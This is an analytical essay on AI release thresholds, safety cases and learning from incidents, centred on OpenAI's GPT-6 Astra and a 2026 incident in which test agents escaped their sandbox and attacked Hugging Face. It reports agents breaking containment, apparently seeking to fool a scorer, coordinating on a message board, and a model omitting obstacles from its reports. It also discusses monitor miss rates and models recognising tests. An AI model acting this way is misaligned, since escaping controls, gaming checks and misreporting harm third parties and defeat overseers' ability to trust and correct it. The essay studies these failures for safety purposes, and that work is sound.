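Even the measurements behind a safety case can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to rank models, but a safety case also requires an estimate of how often a model will misbehave.

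Anthropic described its 2024 example safety cases as sketches and thought a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a full safety case would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. No company has yet published a convincing limit, so for now the main benefit of a safety case is that it gives critics specific claims to challenge.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, let the rest continue, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

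By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met those requirements, and OpenAI was moving the paused work to more secure systems, starting with safety research. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

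Meanwhile, in further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

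On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It published evidence on two routes to harm, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | None |

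Astra let through about a fifth as many harmful requests as the earlier model, before counting the filters and monitors that might stop those requests. But if each new way of disguising a request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once.

The second result is encouraging because the test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. How encouraging depends on the number of tests and on whether GPT-6 Astra recognised them as tests. Mowshowitz considers the model highly aware of being tested. Neither result shows how much risk remains, and OpenAI's announcement did not state a minimum score for Astra.

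OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The general version had stronger restrictions on cyber work. A small group of testers received the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review the flagged action, but for API customers the task would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

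### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

OpenAI had committed in writing to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It slowed Astra's development but did not halt all of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown, but the written rule for Critical models requires a halt.

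OpenAI has two reasonable defences. First, it did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September, so the duty to halt may not have applied in August. Second, the rule allows development to resume once the company has specified adequate protections. In August, OpenAI described stronger isolation, tighter network restrictions and wider monitoring, and it allowed work on Astra only where those controls were in place. If those controls met a Critical standard, the continued work complied with the rule.

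OpenAI appears never to have published a standard for the Critical level. Its framework gives examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while the 2025 version was still in force. The September announcement describes many safeguards but does not specify the results that a future Critical model would need.

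OpenAI specified protections for Astra but did not publish a standard for judging whether they were enough, though it may have applied one internally. The large training run restarted four days before the company announced the Critical rating. Outsiders cannot tell whether the controls on that run met the written rule or whether OpenAI interpreted the rule to fit the controls.

### Holds for other reasons

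A developer can also hold back a model because of how it behaves. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, so a dangerous capability alone did not prevent release.

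OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber and High for AI self-improvement. The new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are not good enough, because a more capable model can do more harm with the same faults and may be better at recognising tests. His objection applies to any gate that requires only that a new model behave as well as the last one.

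Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, although its policy had no cyber threshold that would require this. Voluntary restrictions like this let a company respond to dangers that its written rules don't cover. But the company can drop them without breaking any commitment, so outsiders can rely on them less.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended after launch, for about 18 days. A hold at that stage disrupts people who have begun to depend on the model, and it cannot undo any harmful help the model has already given.

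### Why a head start helps defenders

Releasing a cyber model to defenders first gives them time to fix software before attackers have the same tool. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders can fix it and how long attackers go without an equally capable model.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it repair 100 a week. Once attackers have the model too, each flaw still open at the start of a week leads to an average of $1 million of damage that week. (All the numbers here are invented.)

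If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit 1,000 open flaws in the first week, 900 in the second, and so on. The damage adds up to $5.5 billion. If defenders get it six weeks earlier, only 400 flaws remain at general release, and the damage falls to $1 billion.

Each extra week of delay prevents less damage than the one before. The first week prevents $1 billion, the seventh $400 million, and the eighth $300 million. If each week costs the public and the developer $350 million in lost benefits, the best head start is seven weeks.

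A developer considering only its own finances might choose no head start. If it bore the full cost of delay but only a tenth of the damage from attacks, the first week of a head start would save it $100 million in damage but cost it $350 million in delay.

The result also depends on other developers. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone after three weeks, 700 flaws would still be open, and a longer delay by the first developer would not keep the ability from attackers. Fear of being overtaken may therefore lead each company to shorten its head start, even if all of them would prefer a longer one.

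Repairs may be slower than the example assumes. If defenders fixed only 20 flaws a week, a six-week head start would leave 880 open. A repair protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. The developer also has to choose the right early users. Giving large software companies early access would not directly help a hospital that runs an old program nobody maintains, and one criminal among the vetted users could end the head start for everyone.

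Defenders usually need longer in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers, whereas a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. A few weeks of early access could help scientists begin that work but would rarely be enough to finish it.

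## Whether repeated releases can calibrate the thresholds

Each step of a staged release carries risk, but it also lets the developer see how people use the model and what goes wrong. The developer could use that experience to correct thresholds and cutoffs that were too strict or too loose. This can work well for harms that happen often, but a long run of harmless releases is much weaker evidence about catastrophes than it seems.

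### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that AI improves gradually. If dangerous abilities arrived in a single leap, developers would learn little from earlier, weaker models and could only practise being careful. OpenAI says it once expected such a leap, so it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of models, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting its history.

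OpenAI's early experience supports part of this argument. About two years after it began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it had found limitations in existing tests. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

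OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, in which case it might test them in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users instead of releasing them publicly.

### How the feedback loop works

OpenAI describes iterative deployment in general terms. A developer that wanted to calibrate a cutoff this way could follow a simple procedure:

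1. Choose a cutoff on a test, release the models that score below it, and hold the rest.
2. Count the harm that the released models cause over some period.
3. Update the estimate of how much harm models with such scores cause.
4. Raise the cutoff if the estimate is well below the tolerable limit, lower it if the estimate is above the limit, and start again.

Suppose a developer will tolerate 100 cases of serious fraud a month. It sees 40 cases with a cutoff of 60 on a fraud test, 70 with a cutoff of 65, and 130 with a cutoff of 70, so it goes back to 65. The experiment led to 30 more frauds than the developer meant to allow, but the developer now knows roughly how high it can set the cutoff.

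OpenAI went through a version of this loop in 2026 with a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model, during limited use inside the company, got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

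This is good evidence that limited use can expose faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the corrections worked, because OpenAI checked the new safeguards on only a small set of the situations that had prompted them and reported no counts. The failures were also survivable and happened often enough to be noticed.

The same procedure fails badly when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose models become catastrophically dangerous at a score of 83, and the developer starts with a cutoff of 60 and raises it by 5 after every harmless period. It sees no catastrophe at 60, 65, 70, 75 or 80. It would have seen the same five results if no score were dangerous, so it raises the cutoff to 85. It then discovers the danger by releasing a model that scores 83 or higher.

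### What a harmless record can show

Even a developer that never moves its cutoff learns little from releases that go well. Suppose it begins with an estimate that each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and holds that estimate about as firmly as if it had already watched 100 releases and seen one catastrophe. Statisticians write this starting belief as Beta(1, 99). The updated estimate is then:

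*(1 + catastrophes seen) ÷ (100 + releases made)*

After 20 harmless releases, the estimate is 1/120, or 0.83%. The small change is reasonable, because a developer whose true risk was 1% would have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of also seeing 20 harmless releases. The developer would need 100 harmless releases to halve its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, which would take more than eight years at one release a month. If one of the first 20 releases caused a catastrophe, the estimate would be 1.67%, twice what it is after 20 harmless ones.

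The result also depends on how confident the developer was in its first estimate. If it started at 1% but was much less sure, with a belief of Beta(0.1, 9.9), 20 harmless releases would lower the estimate to 0.33%. If it was much surer, with Beta(10, 990), the same releases would lower it only to 0.98%. Two members of a safety committee could therefore agree on the risk beforehand, watch the same 20 releases, and end up with estimates that differ by a factor of three, with no way to tell from the record which of them had been right to start with.

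These calculations all treat releases as identical trials, but each frontier model differs from the last. A developer could allow for this by giving old releases less weight. If a release loses 10% of its weight each time a new model comes out, a harmless record of any length never counts for more than 10 releases, and the estimate never falls below 0.91%. If a release loses half its weight each time, those limits become two releases and 0.98%. In either case, the developer can never halve its estimate by releasing models without incident.

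### Looking for an unknown danger line

A different model treats each release as a move to an untested level of capability. Capability runs from 0 to 1, with a danger line somewhere in between, and the developer considers every position of the line equally likely. Each unit of added capability brings a benefit *B*, and crossing the line causes a loss *C*.

Suppose the developer has safely reached level *x*. The line must then lie between *x* and 1, so a small further step of size *d* crosses it with probability *d* ÷ (1 − *x*). The step earns *B* × *d* and has an expected cost of *C* × *d* ÷ (1 − *x*). The developer should go on as long as the benefit is larger, and stop at:

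*x = 1 − C/B*

If the whole range of capability is worth $10 billion and crossing the line costs $4 billion, the developer stops at 0.6. A developer that starts from zero has a 60% chance of crossing the line before reaching that point, but the plan is still the best one under these assumptions because the benefits are large compared with the harm. If crossing the line costs at least as much as the whole range is worth, the developer should never take the first step, or should stop where it is if it has already come some way safely.

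If the developer collected the full benefit but paid for only a tenth of the $4 billion in damage, it would go much further before stopping, to 0.96.

In the danger-line model, each harmless step makes the next one more dangerous, because the line must lie somewhere in the shrinking range that remains. A step of 0.1 has a 10% chance of crossing the line at the start, 20% once the developer has reached 0.5, and 50% once it has reached 0.8. A clean record is usually read the opposite way, as in the calculation with repeated gambles, where each harmless release made the next one look safer.

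Both answers depend on what the developer believed before the first release. The risk rises in the danger-line model because the developer was certain that the line lay below 1. Without that ceiling, it could reasonably think each new step just as risky as the last, however many had gone well. A harmless record lowers the risk of the next step into new territory only if the developer already had reason to think that danger was either close by or very far away. People who disagree about whether AI companies have earned more freedom to release may have started with different beliefs about where the danger lies.

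The model simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity, although an AI system may be weak at chemistry and strong at breaking into computers. It also holds safeguards and attackers fixed, treats every crossing as equally bad, and assumes that a developer knows at once when it has crossed the line.

### When the harm arrives late

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) drop the assumption that a planner learns immediately whether it has triggered a catastrophe. In their model, crossing an unknown line triggers a catastrophe, but the catastrophe arrives only after an unpredictable delay. Until then, the planner cannot tell whether it has crossed the line. Liski and Salanié call the chance that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy" of the past.

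Suppose a release has a 10% chance of crossing the line, and once a developer has crossed it, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening each year. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the chance that one is on its way falls from 10% to about 5%, and after a second such year it is below 3%. Now suppose the developer releases a more capable model every three months, each with a 10% chance of crossing the line if earlier ones have not. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance that one is already on its way is about 25%.

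The second developer has made four releases without harm so far and the first has made only one, but the second has more reason to worry because it took on new risks before enough time had passed to rule out harm from the earlier ones. Frontier developers may be in a similar position, because a person who learned something dangerous from a model could need months or years to gather materials and use that knowledge. By then, the developer might have replaced the model several times.

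Liski and Salanié find that the right response to a large legacy depends on whether stopping would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner should pull back, wait while the legacy shrinks, and then expand again to the earlier level or beyond. Two planners with the same values at the same level may therefore need opposite policies if one reached that level quickly and the other slowly. If pulling back would prevent little of the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner less cautious, because it has more reason to take the benefits while they last.

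Their examples are pandemics and climate change, so applying their argument to AI extends it. The extended argument suggests that a developer has much less to gain from a pause after publishing a model's weights than when it can still close accounts and withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights could also more easily persuade itself that caution no longer matters.

### Whether waiting teaches as much as releasing

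Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a powerful new technology one sector at a time. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage if both happen.

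As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so more sectors should adopt the technology, slowly at first and faster only once society is fairly sure it is safe. When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because its power to do harm also grows faster. Private firms adopt too quickly because they do not pay for all the damage. If a government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

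The case for gradual adoption relies on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, and so learns as much by waiting as by releasing. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology becomes widespread. If people could discover harms only through use, they would learn nothing by waiting. Faster adoption might then be better, especially where a sector could easily switch back.

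Whether repeated releases can calibrate the thresholds for AI models probably depends on how rare the harm is. In a trial with 10,000 sessions a day, a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions will appear about ten times a day, and the developer will learn little more about it by opening the model to everyone. A failure that happens once in 10 million sessions will appear about once every 1,000 days. The developer could find it sooner with a public release, but if the failure is catastrophic, the public would suffer the harm that the release was meant to help prevent. A limited release therefore gives the developer most of what it can safely learn.

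### Exploring in small safe steps

Engineers sometimes need to tune a machine without knowing which settings would break it. Safe-exploration algorithms do this by moving outwards from settings known to be safe.

Suppose a tank will burst if the pressure goes above 100. At a dial setting of 20 the pressure is 70, and engineers know that it cannot rise by more than 10 for each unit on the dial. Any setting up to 23 must then be safe. The algorithm tries 23, measures a pressure of 80, and can now go as far as 25. It approaches the limit in shrinking steps without bursting a tank. It needs a starting point known to be safe and a bound on how quickly the danger can change from one setting to the next.

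In April 2025, OpenAI thought it had a safe starting point. The second version of its Preparedness Framework says that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By September 2026, the company was releasing a model it rated Critical. When a model would be dangerous without safeguards, the developer's starting point is safe only as long as those safeguards hold.

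Bounding the change between releases is harder. OpenAI points out that models have grown steadily more useful, but danger can rise much faster than usefulness. Suppose a model has to complete all ten steps of an attack. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Tests of single steps would show steady progress even as the model went from almost never completing the attack to completing it more often than not.

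Behaviour can change abruptly too. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met a barrier in their computing environment. The long-running model kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier, then posted its work on a public website. A new way around a model's safeguards can also suddenly raise the danger, even when the model itself hasn't changed.

The tank in the example also has a pressure gauge, which gives the algorithm readings as the pressure rises from 70 to 80, while the tank is still intact. AI developers can measure a model's abilities and how often its safeguards fail, but they have no instrument that shows the chance of a catastrophe rising from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

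Developers have more control over access than over capability. They can let 100 people use a model before 1,000, limit how long it runs, or withhold its most powerful tools. Harm from ordinary misuse should grow roughly in proportion to the number of users, so expanding access in smaller steps makes this risk rise more gradually. Small steps help less against harm that a single malicious user could cause.

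### No outcomes for the models held back

A developer that withholds a model never learns what would have happened after a release. Similarly, a bank that turns down a loan applicant does not find out whether that person would have repaid.

In the earlier example with a low cutoff, the developer held back 51 of 100 models, of which 19 were dangerous and 32 were safe. After a year, it would have outcomes only for the 49 models it released, so it could not tell the 32 needless holds from the 19 that prevented harm. If all 49 released models did well, supporters of the cutoff could say it was working and critics could say it was far too strict, and the record would be consistent with both claims.

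OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up too easily. Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. OpenAI has its internal test results, but without a public release nobody can compare the harm the model would have done with the work it would have done for users.

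A bank can learn about the applicants it normally refuses by lending to a few of them and absorbing the losses. An AI developer cannot responsibly do the same with a model that might help cause an epidemic. It can get partial evidence by using the model internally, offering it to vetted users, or watching what happens when a competitor releases something similar. The behavior of vetted users, in particular, is poor evidence of what criminals would do, because the vetting is meant to keep criminals out.

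### Attackers, attribution and consent

Attackers change their methods in response to what they find. A year without incidents may mean that a model is safe, or that the people who would misuse it have not yet learned how. Fraud is common enough that a developer can notice when a new method spreads and respond, but the first sign of a new method for a catastrophic attack could be the attack itself.

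Even when harm occurs, a developer may not know that its model contributed. It can see requests and answers but not what users do with the answers, and a criminal may have used several companies' models along with ordinary tools. Public statistics do not help much. If there are an average of 300 serious attacks on hospitals each year, chance alone will typically move the total up or down by about 17, so a model that caused 15 extra attacks would not stand out in one year's figures. Investigators would have to trace individual attacks to the model, which they can rarely do if the attacker ran it on a private computer.

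Calibrating thresholds by releasing models is also an experiment on people who have not agreed to take part. Volunteers in a drug trial accept the risk, and an independent board can stop the trial. The hospital patients and bank customers whom a wrong release would harm have neither protection, while the developer gets both the revenue and the information. Society allows many activities that put bystanders at some risk, and the public benefits when developers learn to make models safer. These are reasons to let someone other than the developer help decide how much risk the experiment may impose.

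### Checking forecasts against real use

Developers have begun to compare their predictions of ordinary misbehaviour with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how the released model had behaved, and compared predictions with outcomes retrospectively for earlier models from 2025. Across 60 combinations of a behaviour and a release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

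The forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by half or more. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, while the older tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The result is slightly weakened because the team updated its forecasting software after GPT-5.4 came out, so some forecasts were made after the release, though still without knowledge of the outcomes.

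The team also used the comparison to find out why its forecasts had failed. It had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from that model's own period of public use, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A developer could not have learned this from tests alone, and can apply it to the next model.

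Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more within the period of a single release than between releases, partly because OpenAI adjusts its systems while a model is in use. A forecast calibrated on one month's figures might therefore be wrong the next month.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts of the same kind. When the team replaced OpenAI's private data with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. About 64% of the time, forecasts from the public data still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more.

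Forecasts like these still miss the rarest failures, because a simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. In 2025, Jones and colleagues forecast rarer failures but did not check the forecasts against real use.

### What feedback can and cannot calibrate

If a developer estimates a rate by counting *k* independent events, chance typically puts the estimate off by a fraction of about 1 ÷ √*k*. The error is about 10% for 100 events and 1% for 10,000. At a 1% risk of catastrophe per release, a developer would need about 10,000 releases to see 100 catastrophes. If it has seen none, it can only use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate.

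| Quantity | What the developer sees after release | Can use calibrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms by filters | Blocked requests that staff can review, and complaints | Yes |
| Forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour | Actual rates in large samples | Yes, while use stays similar |
| How often attackers defeat safeguards | The successes that monitors detect | Partly, since some go unnoticed |
| Frequent misuse, such as fraud | Banned accounts and victims' reports | Partly, since harm is hard to trace |
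| Whether a hold was needless | Internal or vetted use at most | Rarely |
| Chance of catastrophe per release | Usually nothing | No |
| Capability at which catastrophe becomes likely | Nothing until a model has passed it | No |

Even where feedback works, a developer that adjusts a filter only in response to what it can see will tend to loosen it. Suppose the filter blocks 10,000 requests a day, and staff who review 400 of them find that 380 were harmless. The developer learns that about 95% of the blocks are false alarms, and customers are complaining about them. But it hears nothing from the people whose harmful requests got through.

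The developer can correct for this by sending staged harmful requests through the live system. If the filter stops 970 out of 1,000, it misses about 3% of attacks of that kind, and the developer can check that this share does not rise as it reduces false alarms. The developer would still have to guess how closely its staged requests resemble those of a capable attacker. The miss rate also does not measure how much damage the missed requests could do, so the developer cannot use it to decide how capable a model can safely be put behind the filter.

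## Learning from incidents and near misses

A company that releases twenty models without harm learns little about the chance of a catastrophe, but it can learn a lot from a single event that goes wrong. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations interpret events too rare for ordinary statistics. An organisation can examine each event in far more detail than usual and work out what would have happened if it had gone slightly differently.

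A developer might assume that AI agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) cannot communicate. A thousand uneventful tests would not confirm this, because the agents might be able to communicate but have no reason to try. A single message between two agents would prove the assumption false. If the developer then found out how and why the agent had sent the message, it could look for the same mechanism in its other tests.

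Near misses, which could have led to a catastrophe but did not, are more common than disasters and do far less harm. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so.

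### Counting the steps towards a disaster

Nuclear regulators try to identify such warnings with precursor analysis. In a programme that began in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a real fault at a reactor and calculates the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed and allowed core damage. A fault counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

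An AI developer could apply the same method to containment failures, in which a model gets out of its sandbox:

*severe events per year = containment failures per year × chance that monitoring misses one × chance that a missed failure causes severe harm*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 12 containment failures a year. Monitoring misses 1 in 10, and 1 in 50 of the missed failures causes severe harm. The expected rate is 0.024 severe events a year (12 × 0.1 × 0.02), or one in about 42 years. A developer that counted only severe events would know far less, because after one year without any, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of three a year.

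Some of these inputs are easier to measure than others. The developer can count the containment failures it finds, and it can stage escapes to see how many its monitoring misses. But only about one real failure a year gets past the monitoring, so the developer would need decades to learn what share of these failures cause severe harm. It has to estimate that share from simulations and expert judgement. If the share is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 50, the developer should expect a severe event about every eight years.

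The calculation also underestimates the rate of severe events if the barriers fail together. Suppose 1 in 100 containment failures comes from a fault that also disables the monitoring and everything else that would limit the harm. With 12 containment failures a year, that fault would add 0.12 severe events a year, raising the total to about 0.144, or about one every seven years. The developer would have an 89% chance of not seeing the shared fault in a given year.

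### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with the safeguards it uses for customers switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had directed them to.

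OpenAI's technical report dates the escape to 8 July and the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert about suspicious activity until 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

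OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a gate just before release would not have stopped it.

This single incident left thousands of smaller events to study. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined it at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Others wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and refused to take part.

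The records suggest why it happened. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that reasoned more before answering were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model during training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which probably made such behaviour more likely.

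The two investigations disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

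The difference between the two explanations matters when a company chooses a remedy. Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding a model for reporting that it is stuck, would help in either case.

The incident also shows how barriers can fail together. The agents used the same internal software service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. OpenAI ran monitors on models' written reasoning during much of its other work, but not during these tests. It concluded that each protection should work independently of the others.

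### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these chances as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
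| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a message board and suspicious network activity | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known routes and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the attack |

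In May, agents had also used Hugging Face credentials they found online to create a repository on its site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but both incidents involved Hugging Face and similar methods.

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. The tests asked models to attack software, so an alert about suspicious network activity may have seemed normal. Stopping every test that raised such an alert would have halted many tests needlessly. Still, the agents had gained administrator control of the service on 26 June, so by the next day few barriers remained. Responders using precursor analysis would have focused on those barriers rather than on the absence of harm so far.

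People tend to judge near misses by how they turned out. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew that earlier missions had survived a hazard were more willing to risk it themselves.

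Organisations can develop the same habit over years. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the staff had mostly followed NASA's rules but gradually came to accept more damage as normal.

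The same drift could occur at an AI company that records every sandbox escape as a minor technical fault. An escape that harms nobody still shows that at least one barrier failed. Unless another barrier stopped the model, the escape is not evidence that the other barriers work, because the model may simply have had no reason to go further.

### What OpenAI changed

The incident led OpenAI to put gates inside its research as well as before release. The company gives Astra's abilities as another reason for some of these changes, so the incident may not account for all of them. Besides the pauses and the rebuilt training environment, it made these changes:

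- OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Research tasks that stopped after the incident need individual clearance before they restart, and OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who may approve this.
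- During training, the severity of misbehaviour determines whether OpenAI contains the model at once, corrects it during the run, or corrects it before the next one.

The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. This change makes sense if a missed attack is much worse than a short interruption.

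Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also stopped tests of frontier models from running code or using internet tools. It then considered each workload separately, so it could restore low-risk work without waiting until every system was ready.

### Whether the new monitoring works

OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. An alert would have reached its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. If staff had acted on it, they could have prevented the attack.

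The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the event closely and, during its investigation, improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. If the system in the replay included those improvements, its success is weaker evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar attack. The replay also measures only detection, and in June staff received an alert but did not stop the test.

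The escape of 20 September was a fairer test of the monitors, because nobody could have adjusted them for it in advance. They flagged it within 15 minutes, whereas in July the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after the escape.

The 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the task, which broke the rule only if the September alert was one of these. Either way, the human decision was now the slowest step, and the central stop system that OpenAI introduced in November does not shorten it. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to interventions.

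Even if the replay counts as a fair trial, two detections in two events are weak evidence about how likely monitoring is to miss the next one. A monitor that missed 77% of escapes would still have about a 5% chance of catching both. If OpenAI staged 30 varied escapes and the monitor caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall from 77% to about 10%. OpenAI would also need to stage some escapes with models that try to hide their reasoning. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that a model's reasoning does not always reveal its motives.

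### Repairing more than the last fault

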